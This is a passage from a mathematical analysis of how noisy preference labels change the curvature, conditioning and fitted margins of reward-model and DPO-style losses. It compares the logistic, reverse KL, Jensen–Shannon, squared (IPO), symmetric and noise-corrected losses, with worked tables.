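This works because the logistic loss has the same second derivative under either label. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues) also uses this symmetry, proving that if a convex loss has the same second derivative under both labels, the paper's noise-corrected version of it stays convex. The logistic, squared and Huber losses meet this condition; the Huber loss is quadratic over a middle range and linear beyond it. The hinge loss has its only kink at z = 1 under one label and at z = −1 under the other, so label flips shift weight from one kink to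 the other.

A small change to the logistic loss can make its curvature differ between the two labels, so that the expected curvature depends on q. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compares the standard loss with a version that subtracts the annotator's stated strength of preference from the model's margin. For a strength of 3, the curvature peaks at z = 3 if the label favours the first response and at z = −3 if it favours the second. The expected curvature at z = 3 is 0.25q + 0.0025(1 − q), so flips that lower q also lower the curvature. Another version multiplies the loss by the strength. For a strength of 3, this triples the curvature under either label, so the expected curvature still doesn't depend on q. It does depend on q if the two labels of a pair have different weights, as in some corrections for noise.

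### How flat the loss becomes in practice

For large z the curvature is close to e^(−z), which eventually becomes too small to compute reliably. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, study classifiers trained with cross-entropy, which for two classes is the logistic loss. In the standard implementation with 32-bit arithmetic, rounding makes the correct class's gradient exactly zero once that class leads by more than about 16, while the gradients of the other classes remain slightly above zero. This imbalance can make parameters grow exponentially and cause sudden jumps in the loss. Code that evaluates log(1 + e^(−z)) directly can avoid the rounding error, but the gradient at z = 16 is still only about one ten-millionth. When 10% of labels are flipped, the expected loss is minimised at a margin of at most log 9, or about 2.2, so margins of 16 arise only if the model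 fits individual labels.

Preference training may never get near the flat region. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tracked the average of σ(z)σ(−z) during a DPO run and found 0.24993 over the first 83 steps and 0.23724 over the rest of training. If every pair had the same margin, the later value would correspond to |z| = 0.46. Because that value is so close to the maximum of ¼, at most about 5% of the pairs could have had almost no curvature over that period. The average gradient norm before clipping tripled, from 29.9 to 90.3, which a 5% drop in the curvature of the loss can't explain. The way the margins depend on the network's parameters must have mattered more.

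### Curvature at the minimum

At the minimum σ(z) = q, so the curvature there is q(1 − q). This equals the variance of the slope, so the pairs with the most sharply curved minima also give the noisiest gradients. Substituting q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p gives

q(1 − q) = ε(1 − ε) + (1 − 2ε)²p(1 − p).

Because the last term is never negative, the curvature at the loss minimum under uniform flips never falls below ε(1 − ε), however large the reward gap. At ε = 0.1, this lower bound is 0.09. With clean labels, the curvature is p(1 − p), which tends to zero as the gap grows.

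The table shows the minimum and its curvature for several gaps, with T = T* = 1. The last two columns give the largest possible curvature, ¼, divided by the curvature at the minimum.

| Gap Δ | Minimum, no flips | Minimum, 10% flips | Curvature, no flips | Curvature, 10% flips | Ratio, no flips | Ratio, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.197 | 0.216 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
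| 2 | 2 | 1.42 | 0.105 | 0.157 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.05 | 0.018 | 0.101 | 14 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 2.18 | 0.0025 | 0.092 | 101 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.19 | 0.0003 | 0.090 | 746 | 2.8 |

For a gap of 8, flips move the minimum from z = 8 to z = 2.19 and raise its curvature from 0.0003 to 0.090. The clean loss also has a curvature of 0.090 at z = 2.19, but it is still decreasing there. Without flips, any margin between about 6.3 and 12 gives an expected loss within 0.001 of the lowest value. With flips, that range shrinks to between 2.05 and 2.35, so the noisy labels determine the fitted margin much more precisely, but at the wrong value.

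A model that starts with equal rewards for both responses begins at z = 0, where the curvature is ¼. The curvature then decreases steadily to q(1 − q) at the minimum. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest over that stretch is a condition number, equal to 1/(4q(1 − q)). For a clean gap of 8, it is 746 without flips and 2.8 with them.

Theorists who work with clean comparisons often get a floor on p(1 − p) by restricting the rewards. Fotakis, Kalavasis and Tzamos (2023), in *Perfect Sampling from Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that the strengths of any two compared items differ by at most a factor φ, which keeps the variance of every comparison away from zero. In the notation used here, this limits |Δ|/T* to log φ, so p(1 − p) is at least φ/(1 + φ)². For φ = 9 the floor is 0.09, the same as a flip rate of 10% produces. In general, flips at rate ε give the same floor as clean data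 in which no response is more than (1 − ε)/ε times as strong as the one it is compared with. However, flips provide the floor for gaps of any size, and they do so by distorting the fitted margins.

### Model temperature

The curvatures so far are with respect to the scaled margin z. The margin between a reward model's outputs is d = Tz. By the chain rule, the slope in d is (σ(d/T) − q)/T and the curvature is σ(d/T)σ(−d/T)/T². The minimum is at d = T log(q/(1 − q)). Doubling T doubles the fitted margin and divides the curvature at any given z by four.

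The largest curvature in d is 1/(4T²), and the curvature at the minimum is q(1 − q)/T². The temperature cancels from their ratio, which remains 1/(4q(1 − q)). Gradient descent shows why. A step in d with step size η changes z according to

z ← z − (η/T²)(σ(z) − q),

so a higher temperature has the same effect on z as a smaller step size. Multiplying η by T² gives exactly the same sequence of z values as at T = 1. In DPO with β = 0.1, for instance, T is 10, so the curvature in the log-ratio difference h is at most 0.0025, and the corresponding step size is 100 times as large.

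Some methods, such as LSC-DPO, change the temperature β during training. LSC-DPO lowers β when the average scaled margin in a batch exceeds a target and raises it when the margin falls short. Over the later part of training, this kept the average of σ(z)σ(−z) at 0.24371, compared with 0.23724 for standard DPO. Qu and colleagues describe this as keeping the objective away from the flat, low-curvature region. That is true of the curvature in z, but the curvature in h also contains the factor β². If h stays fixed while β is halved so that z falls from 2 to 1, σ(z)σ(−z) rises from 0.105 to 0.197, but the curvature in h falls by about half. LSC-DPO did improve benchmark results, raising the length-controlled win rate of one 8-billion-parameter model from 19.2% to 22.7%, but the higher average of σ(z)σ(−z) doesn't by itself show that better curvature was the reason.

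The cancellation also requires every pair to have the same temperature. Rho discusses earlier findings that a high β suits pairs with an obvious winner and a low β suits close ones. The higher β is meant to prevent overfitting on the obvious pairs, but it would also raise their curvature in h relative to that of the close pairs. For a clean pair with a gap of 8 to have the same curvature at its minimum as a pair with a gap of 2, its β would have to be almost 18 times as high.

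### Reward gap and labeller temperature

The labeller's temperature T* and the reward gap Δ affect the clean loss only through their ratio, because p = σ(Δ/T*). If u = |Δ|/T*, the clean curvature at the minimum is

p(1 − p) = 1/(e^u + 2 + e^(−u)),

which is close to e^(−u) when u is large. Each increase of T* in the gap then divides the curvature by about 2.7. In the table, the curvature falls by a factor of about 53 between a gap of 4 and a gap of 8. Raising T* from 1 to 2 would undo that drop for the pair with a gap of 8, and would also move its minimum in z from 8 to 4.

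Raising the model's temperature T does not change the condition number, but raising T* lowers it by bringing q closer to one half. If both rise together, the fitted margin d still equals Δ, but the loss is minimised at a value of z closer to zero.

A flat minimum makes the reward gap hard to estimate. For Bradley–Terry reward models, Sun and colleagues bound the error in the estimated gap by the error in the estimated probability times a factor of the form 1/(p(1 − p)), where p lies between the true and estimated probabilities. The factor is about 10 for a gap of 2 and about 3,000 for a gap of 8. An error of 0.0001 in the probability therefore changes the estimated gap by about 0.001 when the gap is 2 and by about 0.3 when it is 8. They conclude that labellers should compare responses with fairly similar rewards.

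Datasets with many such pairs already have well-curved minima without any flips. Aouad and colleagues drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model and found that 33.6% differed from a noiseless labeller's. If all pairs had the same gap, p(1 − p) would be 0.223. If some pairs were exact ties and the rest had certain winners, the average would be 0.168. The true average lies between these values, not far below the maximum of 0.25. Flipping 10% of the labels would raise it to between 0.198 and 0.233, an increase of at most 18%.

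### Flip rate

For obvious pairs, even a low flip rate shifts the minimum substantially. With a gap of 8 and ε = 0.01, the minimum moves from 8 to 4.56 and the curvature rises from 0.0003 to 0.010, about 30 times as high. Raising the flip rate from 1% to 10% increases the curvature by another factor of about nine. For a gap of 1, a 10% flip rate raises the curvature by only a tenth.

For soft labels, *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) suggests averaging over the flips if their rate is known, or ignoring them if the rate is small and there are enough raters. However, adding raters doesn't bring q closer to p, so whether a flip rate is small enough to ignore depends on the gap. A 1% rate changes p by at most one percentage point, which is negligible for predicting labels, but it almost halves the fitted margin when the gap is 8.

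Labels can also flip more often in one direction than the other. Qu, Li and Yuan use a flip rate of ε₀ for labels that should favour the first response and ε₁ for those that should favour the second. Then q = (1 − ε₀)p + ε₁(1 − p), which lies between ε₁ and 1 − ε₀ if ε₀ + ε₁ < 1. The lower bound on the curvature becomes the smaller of ε₀(1 − ε₀) and ε₁(1 − ε₁). If flips occur in only one direction, this bound is zero, and the minima stay flat for pairs whose clear winner is never mislabelled.

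Curvature also cannot be used to detect when asymmetric flips reverse the recorded majority. In the earlier example, such flips turn a 60% majority into 44% of the recorded labels, but the curvature at the minimum rises only from 0.240 to 0.246. The minimum moves from 0.41 to −0.24, so the model learns to rank the wrong response first.

### Does noise smooth the landscape?

Label noise does not make the landscape smoother in the strict sense, because the upper bound on the curvature is ¼ in z and 1/(4T²) in d at any flip rate. Uniform flips do make it better conditioned, because they move the minima of large-gap pairs to places with more curvature, but this also makes it less flat around those minima. At a flip rate of 45%, even a pair with a gap of 8 has a condition number of just 1.01, but its minimum is at z = 0.20, where the model barely distinguishes the two responses.

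The improvement in conditioning also depends on which labels are wrong. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset have a gap of 0.5 and the other half a gap of 8. The table compares two ways of flipping 10% of all labels.

| Flips | Curvature at the minimum, gap 0.5 | Curvature at the minimum, gap 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.235 | 0.0003 |
| 10% of labels on every pair | 0.240 | 0.090 |
| 20% of labels on pairs with a gap of 0.5 only | 0.245 | 0.0003 |

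When all the flips fall on close pairs, they slightly raise a curvature that was already near its maximum and leave the curvature of large-gap pairs unchanged. The worst condition number is therefore still 746, even though the dataset contains as many wrong labels as under uniform flips. If the flip rate ε varies from pair to pair, each pair's curvature is at least ε(1 − ε) for its own ε, so a high average rate does not guarantee a positive lower bound for an obvious pair that nobody mislabels.

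Human errors probably concentrate on close pairs. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that annotation errors are more common when annotators express only a slight preference. It gives this as a reason for multiplying the loss by the strength of preference, since less reliable labels then count for less. The multiplication also raises the curvature of obvious pairs by the same factor, but tripling 0.0003 gives only about 0.001, about a ninetieth of the curvature that uniform 10% flips produce.

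A higher labeller temperature, which adds errors mostly but not only on close pairs, falls between the two patterns in the table. For a gap of 8, raising T* from 1 to 2 is equivalent to a flip rate of 1.8% and raises the curvature at the minimum from 0.0003 to 0.018. However, the curvature still falls towards zero as the gap grows. At T* = 2, a pair with a gap of 16 has the same curvature of 0.0003 as a pair with a gap of 8 at T* = 1.

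The floor of ε(1 − ε) also assumes that each pair reaches its own minimum. In the example with true rewards of 4, 2 and 0, the best single reward function gave the outer pair a margin of 2.43, which is larger than the 2.05 that minimises that pair's own expected loss. The curvature at 2.43 is 0.074, below the floor of 0.09, even though every label had the same 10% chance of being flipped. The floor for a single pair may therefore not hold in a fitted model where pairs share parameters.

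## Other divergences under the same noise

Flipped labels add only a linear term to the expected logistic loss, so its curvature does not change. With other losses for preference pairs, flips can lower the largest curvature, scale down the whole landscape, or only move the minimum, depending on the loss.

### Comparing the margin with a target

Most of these losses fit the general form of *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun et al.), which measures the distance between the model's scaled margin z and a target gap. The slope depends on the distance chosen, and is a difference of probabilities, σ(z) − σ(target), for KL(target ‖ model) and a difference of margins, z − target, for the squared distance ½(z − target)². In both cases, flipped labels can affect the slope only by changing the target.

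Distill DPO, one of the methods that the framework covers, uses the squared distance and takes its target from a separate reward model rather than from a label. If that reward model was trained on labels with 10% flipped, it may give the example pair a gap of 1.42 instead of 2. The new model then fits 1.42, and the loss has the same curvature as it would with the correct target.

When the target comes from labels, the result can depend on whether the developer averages before or after computing the loss. A developer with many labels for a pair can estimate q and use its log-odds, z_q = log(q/(1 − q)), as the target. A developer with one label per pair has to compute a loss for each label and let training average the losses. The two procedures have the same slope, curvature and minimum for KL(label ‖ model), which is the logistic loss, but not for most other divergences.

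Averaging label by label has a simple structure. If the loss is ℓ(z) when the label favours the first response and ℓ(−z) when it favours the second, the expected loss is

½[ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z)] + (q − ½)[ℓ(z) − ℓ(−z)].

Patrini and colleagues split the loss into even and odd parts, and label flips shrink only the odd part. That part is linear for the logistic loss, but it can be curved for other losses, in which case flips change the curvature.

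### Reverse KL

Swapping the two distributions in the logistic loss's divergence gives the reverse KL,

KL(σ(z) ‖ q) = σ(z) log(σ(z)/q) + σ(−z) log(σ(−z)/(1 − q)).

Write σ′(z) for σ(z)σ(−z), the slope of the logistic function. The slope of the reverse KL is then

σ′(z)(z − z_q),

and its curvature is

σ′(z)[1 + (1 − 2σ(z))(z − z_q)].

The reverse KL has its minimum at z_q and its curvature there is q(1 − q), as for the logistic loss. Elsewhere its curvature depends on q and can be negative. For a pair with a certain winner (p = 1), the curvature at z = −2 is −0.42 with 1% flips and −0.23 with 10% flips. The logistic loss has a curvature of 0.105 there at any flip rate. More noise makes the reverse KL less concave at that point but never convex everywhere, since even at q = ½ its curvature is negative once |z| exceeds about 1.5.

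The smoothness constant L, which is the largest curvature of the loss, also depends on the noise for the reverse KL. It grows by roughly 0.1 for each unit of |z_q|, whereas for the logistic loss it is always ¼. For the pair whose winner is certain, the reverse KL has an L of about 0.73 at a flip rate of 0.1%, 0.53 at 1% and 0.34 at 10%, so the step size 1/L rises from 1.4 to 3.0 over that range. Label noise therefore smooths the reverse KL in the strict sense of lowering the global bound on its curvature, which it does not do for the logistic loss.

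The factor σ′(z) also flattens the reverse KL where the model confidently ranks the pair the wrong way, so such a model gets almost no correction. At z = −6 with 1% flips, the slope is −0.026, compared with −0.99 for the logistic loss. The same flatness limits the harm from a mistaken label, because a label that contradicts a confident model hardly changes it.

### Why EXO needs soft labels

In *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduce EXO, which trains language models with the reverse KL. They prove that maximising a reward minus a KL penalty is the same problem as minimising the reverse KL from the trained model to the optimal one. DPO minimises the forward KL instead. The two have the same solution if the model can represent the optimal distribution. If it can't, the forward KL spreads probability over everything the optimal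 model might write, while the reverse KL concentrates it on the most likely responses.

On a single pair, the logistic loss and the reverse KL have the same minimum, since σ(z) can equal any q strictly between 0 and 1. Their minima can differ when pairs share a reward function. In the earlier example with true rewards of 4, 2 and 0 and 10% flips, the logistic loss fitted margins of 1.21 between neighbours and 2.43 between the extremes. Minimising the reverse KL to the same observed probabilities gives 1.24 and 2.48. The difference is small because no fitted margin is far from the minimum for its own pair.

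With a hard label, q is 1 and the term σ(−z) log(σ(−z)/0) is infinite for every finite z, so there is no gradient to follow. Ji and colleagues therefore smooth each label to (1 − ε, ε) "to avoid infinity when calculating KL divergence". The developer chooses this ε, and it is unrelated to the flip rate, so this section calls it s.

Smoothing makes the loss finite but also decides the answer. A smoothed label has log-odds of +log((1 − s)/s) or −log((1 − s)/s), depending on which response it favours. The slope of the reverse KL is linear in those log-odds, so averaging over labels puts the minimum at

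z = (2q − 1) log((1 − s)/s) = (1 − 2ε)(2p − 1) log((1 − s)/s).

This margin is the average of the labels' log-odds, whereas minimising the logistic loss gives the log-odds of the average label. For the example pair, whose clean log-odds are 2, smoothing at s = 0.01 gives a margin of 3.50 with clean labels and 2.80 with 10% flips. At s = 0.1, the margins are 1.67 and 1.34. The fitted margin therefore depends largely on s.

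Flips therefore lower EXO's smoothness constant less than the formula with z_q implies. With s = 0.01 and when the winner is certain, the largest curvature falls from 0.53 without flips to 0.45 with 10% flips. Flips in single hard labels can't replace smoothing, because each label would still produce an infinite loss.

In the EXO paper's tests on summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on preference pairs beat its starting model 83% of the time with EXO and 57% with DPO. Both methods used the same hyperparameters, including the multiplier on the log-ratios, but their slopes at z = 0 can differ considerably. For example, the slope is 1.15 for EXO with a label smoothed at s = 0.01 and 0.5 for DPO with a hard label. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from the direction of the divergence and how much from larger steps.

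### The f-divergence family

Both directions of KL belong to a family. An f-divergence takes a convex function f with f(1) = 0, called the generator, and averages it over the ratio of two distributions. For a pair with observed probability q it is

F(z) = q f(σ(z)/q) + (1 − q) f(σ(−z)/(1 − q)).

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *f-PO*, turn this into a family of training losses that includes DPO and EXO. They put the model's distribution first in the divergence, so they call DPO's divergence "reverse" and EXO's "forward", while Ji and colleagues use the opposite labels.

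The slope of F is σ′(z)[f′(σ(z)/q) − f′(σ(−z)/(1 − q))]. At z_q both ratios equal 1, so the slope is zero. Differentiating again and setting both ratios to 1 leaves

F″(z_q) = f″(1) q(1 − q).

Every smooth f-divergence therefore has the same curvature at the minimum up to the constant f″(1), which a change of step size cancels. Label flips raise that curvature by the same proportion in all of them. The losses differ away from the minimum, where the ratios are far from 1 and the shape of f matters.

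| Divergence | Generator f(u) | f″(1) | Loss on a hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(label ‖ model), as in DPO | −log u | 1 | finite |
| KL(model ‖ label), as in EXO | u log u | 1 | infinite |
| α-divergence, 0 < α < 1 | (u^(1−α) − (1 − α)u − α)/(α(α − 1)) | 1 | finite |
| Jeffrey (the sum of both KLs) | (u − 1) log u | 2 | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | ½ | finite |
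| Squared Hellinger | (√u − 1)² | ½ | finite |

The last column depends on how fast f grows. As q approaches 1, the second term of F approaches σ(−z) times the limit of f(u)/u for large u. That limit is finite for four of the six generators and infinite for u log u (EXO's divergence) and (u − 1) log u (Jeffrey's), so only those two need soft labels to keep the loss finite. Han and colleagues smooth the labels for all six to avoid what they call a "numerical issue". Their formula divides by the smoothing rate, so a program can't evaluate it at a rate of zero even when the limit is finite.

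The α-divergence moves between the two KLs, approaching EXO's loss as α goes to 0 and DPO's as α goes to 1. Han and colleagues tried several values on Anthropic's dialogue dataset and got the best win rates at α = 0.1. Trained on preference pairs, their best model beat its starting model in 80.5% of comparisons, against 73% for EXO and 58% for DPO. They took the EXO and DPO figures from Ji and colleagues. At α = 0.1 the loss on a hard label is finite but can reach 11.1, so its scale still depends strongly on how certain the labels are. Han and colleagues did not vary the flip rate, and the ranking of divergences might change with noisier labels.

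### Jensen–Shannon

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average and takes the mean of the two KLs. It is half of what the generator in the table produces, so its curvature at the minimum is q(1 − q)/4. With m = (σ(z) + q)/2 for the average probability and z_m for the log-odds of m, its slope is

½σ′(z)(z − z_m).

This is half the reverse KL's slope with z_m in place of z_q. As q goes to 1, z_q grows without limit, but z_m stays bounded because the model's probability keeps m below 1. If the model is confident of the wrong response, m is close to ½ and z_m is close to 0. The loss therefore stays finite for hard labels and never exceeds log 2.

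Multiplying the Jensen–Shannon divergence by 4 gives it the same curvature at its minimum as the KLs, which allows a fair comparison. The largest curvature of the rescaled divergence is about 0.22 for a pair with a certain winner and 0.25 for an evenly split pair. Flips raise this bound slightly, whereas they lower it for the reverse KL. The loss isn't convex either. At z = −2 with a certain winner, the rescaled curvature is −0.19 at a flip rate of 1% and −0.16 at 10%.

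These values describe the divergence from a known q. If training instead averages the divergence over single hard labels, the minimum moves to a larger margin. For the example pair, it is at 5.13 with clean labels and 2.86 with 10% flips, compared with log-odds of 2 and 1.42. A reward model trained this way would be overconfident even with clean labels, and its margin would still be above the true one with 10% flips.

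### What a plotted surface can show

In *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Sun, Xia and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion with several divergences and plotted the resulting losses. They claim that the Jensen–Shannon divergence has the smoothest loss surface and that this smoothness makes training more stable.

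The divergence has a different role in their method. It replaces the KL penalty that keeps the fine-tuned model close to the reference model, and the loss on the label is still logistic. If X₁ and X₂ are the ratios of the fine-tuned model's probability to the reference model's for the preferred and the rejected image, the loss is −log σ(z) with

z = β[f′(X₁) − f′(X₂)].

With the usual KL penalty, f′ is a logarithm plus a constant, which gives DPO. With Jensen–Shannon, f′(X) is log(2X/(1 + X)), which levels off as X grows. The choice of divergence changes how z depends on the model, but as a function of z, the expected loss has the same curvature as before, and label flips add only a linear term.

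A plot of the loss against X₁ and X₂ can show where the slope is steep and whether training raises the preferred image's probability faster than it lowers the rejected one's. The paper also derives the ratio of the slope in X₁ to the slope in X₂, f″(X₁)/f″(X₂). At X₁ = 2 and X₂ = ½, this ratio is 0.25 with the usual KL penalty, 0.125 with Jensen–Shannon and 0.0625 with KL in the opposite direction, so all three losses lower the rejected image's probability faster than they raise the preferred one's.

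Smoothness is harder to judge from such a plot, partly because the divergences differ in scale. At X₁ = X₂ = 1, where training starts, the slope is proportional to βf″(1). Since f″(1) is ½ for Jensen–Shannon and 1 for the usual penalty, the Jensen–Shannon surface starts half as steep at the same β. Doubling β for Jensen–Shannon would remove that difference.

The loss's curvature also depends on the choice of axes. DPO's loss is convex in log X₁ and log X₂, but the Jensen–Shannon version has negative curvature along log X₂ at the start of training whenever β is below 2. Its z is a nonlinear function of these logarithms, so part of the curvature is proportional to the slope σ(z) − q and therefore depends on the flip rate. A surface drawn for a correct label doesn't show this dependence. A plot over two ratios also doesn't show the curvature in the network's parameters, which determines the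 safe step size.

The image results are weak evidence of a difference in training. On 400 prompts, Jensen–Shannon had the highest average on all four measures of human preference. Its aesthetic score was 5.884, against 5.812 with the usual KL penalty, and its score on ImageReward, a model of human taste, was 0.631 against 0.619. The standard deviation of the ImageReward scores across prompts was above 0.9, so the gap of 0.012 is much smaller than one standard error if the two sets of scores are independent. The aesthetic gap is about two standard errors.

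### Squared loss on margins

IPO, short for identity preference optimisation, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. In the notation of DPO, where h is the difference in log-probability ratios, Sun and colleagues write it as (h − 1/(2β))² for a label that favours the first response. The opposite label changes the sign of h, so the expected loss is

q(h − 1/(2β))² + (1 − q)(h + 1/(2β))² = (h − (2q − 1)/(2β))² + q(1 − q)/β².

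Its curvature is 2 everywhere, for every pair and every flip rate. The minimum is at

h = (2q − 1)/(2β) = (1 − 2ε)(2p − 1)/(2β),

so flips shrink the fitted value by the factor 1 − 2ε. With β = 0.1, the example pair's minimum is at h = 3.81 with clean labels and 3.05 with 10% flips. The last term of the expected loss, which no model can remove, rises from 10.5 to 15.7.

The shrinkage is the same for every pair, unlike under the logistic loss, where flips barely change small gaps but cut a gap of 8 to 2.19. This also holds when pairs share parameters, provided that the reward is a linear function of them. Least-squares solutions are linear in their targets, so shrinking every target by 20% shrinks the whole fitted reward function by 20%. In the example with true rewards of 4, 2 and 0, the best fit to clean labels, in units of z = βh, has margins of 0.288 between neighbours and 0.575 between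 the extremes. With 10% flips, these fall to 0.230 and 0.460. Multiplying the fitted rewards by 1.25 would restore the clean fit exactly, which no rescaling could do for the logistic loss.

The drawback of the squared loss is that it compresses large gaps even when the labels are clean. At β = 0.1, the minimum for any single pair cannot exceed h = 5. A pair with a gap of 4 has its minimum at 4.82 and a pair with a gap of 8 has its minimum at 4.997, so the fitted rewards barely distinguish a clear winner from an overwhelming one. We also cannot infer the path IPO takes during training from the constant curvature, because that path depends on the parameters that produce the margins.

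### Symmetric losses

A loss is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals the same constant K for every z. The standard example is the sigmoid loss ℓ(z) = σ(−z), for which K = 1. It is simply the probability that the model gives to the rejected response, without the logarithm. For any symmetric loss, the part of the expected loss that ignores the labels is flat, so flips act on everything that remains:

expected loss with flips = (1 − 2ε) × (expected loss with clean labels) + εK.

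Since ε is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, so a reward function with a lower clean loss than another also has a lower noisy loss, whatever kind of model produced the two. This is the noise-tolerance theorem for symmetric losses, which *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends from classification to reward models. The noise multiplies slopes, curvatures and differences in height by 1 − 2ε and does not move the minimiser.

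Nishimori and colleagues extend the theorem to errors that depend on whether the preferred response came first or second. Swapping the two responses in a pair also swaps the label, so the order can be shuffled without changing the loss. The two error rates then act like a single average rate. In their example, 80% of pairs have the better response first and are never mislabelled, while half of the remaining 20% are mislabelled, which gives an overall flip rate of 10%.

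The averaging works only if a response's position is unrelated to its content. If the error rates depend on which response wins, a symmetric loss offers no protection. In the earlier example of a single pair, 60% of labellers preferred the first response, but uneven errors cut its share of the recorded labels to 44%. The expected sigmoid loss is then −0.12σ(−z) plus a constant, which is lowest when the model ranks the second response as far ahead as possible. An annotator who favours one company's model regardless of quality, which is the paper's motivation for studying uneven errors, could have this effect.

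In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) consider flip rates that vary from pair to pair. Their loss is 1 − tanh(αd) for a label that favours the first response, where d is the margin and α sets the steepness. Since tanh(αd) = 2σ(2αd) − 1, this is twice the sigmoid loss at a temperature of 1/(2α). A flip rate of ε multiplies a pair's contribution by 1 − 2ε, so noisier pairs count for less, and the best compromise between conflicting pairs can change.

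Their theorem avoids this problem by letting α grow without limit and assuming that some reward function orders every pair correctly. In that limit the loss only counts misordered pairs, so a function that misorders none is best under any positive weights. But the gradient of such a loss is zero wherever it is defined, so training needs a finite α, for which uneven flip rates can still move the minimiser. In three simulated control tasks, reward models trained with this loss matched or beat models trained with the logistic loss.

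A symmetric loss, one for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is constant, tolerates noise but can be convex only if it is a straight line, because its curvature at −z is the negative of its curvature at z. Nishimori and colleagues include the straight-line case, the "unhinged" loss, which has no lower bound. The sigmoid loss is bounded, but it is concave for negative z and nearly flat far from zero. At z = −6, when the true winner is certain and 10% of labels are flipped, its slope is −0.002, whereas the logistic loss has a slope of −0.90.

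The sigmoid loss also has no minimum at any finite z on a single pair. It keeps falling as z grows whenever q exceeds one half, so minimising it recovers which response the majority prefers but not by how much. Nishimori and colleagues show that the correct order is enough for the optimal language model under a KL penalty to achieve higher true reward than the reference model, but the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence still requires the correct reward differences.

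EXO can be understood as a mixture. With labels smoothed at rate s, its expected loss equals, up to a constant,

log((1 − s)/s) × (expected sigmoid loss) − H(σ(z)),

where H is the entropy of the model's prediction. The sigmoid part shrinks uniformly under flips. The entropy part pulls z towards zero and so provides a finite minimum. Less smoothing gives the sigmoid part more weight, which brings the loss closer to noise tolerance and pushes the fitted margins further out.

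A loss's name does not reliably indicate whether it is symmetric. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, estimate a divergence between the distributions of preferred and rejected responses, rather than between a label and a prediction. For a single pair with implicit rewards r₁ and r₂, their total-variation loss is ½[σ(r₂) − σ(r₁)]. Swapping the responses reverses its sign, so label flips at rate ε multiply the expected loss by exactly 1 − 2ε. Their reverse-KL loss is e^(−r₁) + r₂, a convex function whose curvature grows without limit as r₁ falls. It has little in common with EXO's loss except the name. Both versions beat other ranking methods on models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, but the experiments kept only rankings with clearly separated scores, so they provide little evidence about noisy labels.

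### Five losses on one pair

The table describes a pair with a gap of 8 and T = T* = 1. Each cell gives the value with clean labels, then with 10% of labels flipped. The divergences measure the distance from q, with Jensen–Shannon multiplied by 4. The squared loss is (z − ½)² for a label that favours the first response. The last column gives the largest absolute curvature.

| Loss | Minimum | Curvature at the minimum | Curvature at z = −2 | Largest curvature |
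|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 8 → 2.19 | 0.0003 → 0.090 | 0.105 → 0.105 | 0.25 → 0.25 |
| Reverse KL | 8 → 2.19 | 0.0003 → 0.090 | −0.69 → −0.23 | 0.83 → 0.34 |
| Jensen–Shannon × 4 | 8 → 2.19 | 0.0003 → 0.090 | −0.19 → −0.16 | 0.22 → 0.24 |
| Squared (IPO) | 0.50 → 0.40 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| Sigmoid | none → none | none → none | −0.080 → −0.064 | 0.096 → 0.077 |

For the reverse KL, label flips reduce the ratio of the largest curvature to the curvature at the minimum from about 2,500 to 3.7, a larger improvement than for the logistic loss, where it falls from 746 to 2.8. Most of the improvement comes from the minimum moving to where the loss is more curved, and only a factor of about 2.5 comes from the fall in the largest curvature. The ratio understates the difficulty of training with the reverse KL, because a model that starts far on the wrong side has to cross a region of negative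 curvature and very small slopes before the conditioning at the minimum matters.

The sigmoid loss is the only other loss whose bound falls, but this does not make training easier. Label flips reduce its slope and curvature by the same 20%, so training on the expected loss with a step size 1.25 times as large follows exactly the same path as training without flips.

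## Losses that correct for label noise

A developer who knows the flip rate ε can build it into the logistic loss through label smoothing, an unbiased version of the loss, or the exact likelihood of flipped labels. These three losses fit different margins and have differently shaped landscapes. Let z be the scaled margin in favour of the response recorded as preferred, so that the standard loss for one label is −log σ(z). z is negative when the label is flipped and the model orders the pair correctly.

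### Conservative DPO

Conservative DPO (cDPO) is label smoothing applied to the recorded label. Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed it in a 2023 note. Because −log σ(−z) = −log σ(z) + z, the smoothed loss simplifies to

−(1 − ε) log σ(z) − ε log σ(−z) = −log σ(z) + εz.

The added term is linear in z, so the curvature is still σ(z)σ(−z). But the term gives the loss a finite minimum at z = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.20 for ε = 0.1. If a model could fit every pair, its margins would settle at that value, whereas under the standard loss they would grow without bound.

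Smoothing labels that already contain flips moves the fitted margin further from the truth. For the example pair (Δ = 2, T* = 1) with 10% flips, smoothing at 10% lowers the fitted margin from 1.42 to 1.07. Chowdhury and colleagues explain that the smoothed, or conservative, loss is an upper bound on the correct loss, which is the exact negative log-likelihood of the flipped labels. The bound follows from Jensen's inequality, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, but the two losses have different minima.

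### Robust DPO

Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury and colleagues introduced, subtracts the loss for the opposite label where conservative DPO adds it:

[−(1 − ε) log σ(z) + ε log σ(−z)]/(1 − 2ε) = −log σ(z) − cz, where c = ε/(1 − 2ε).

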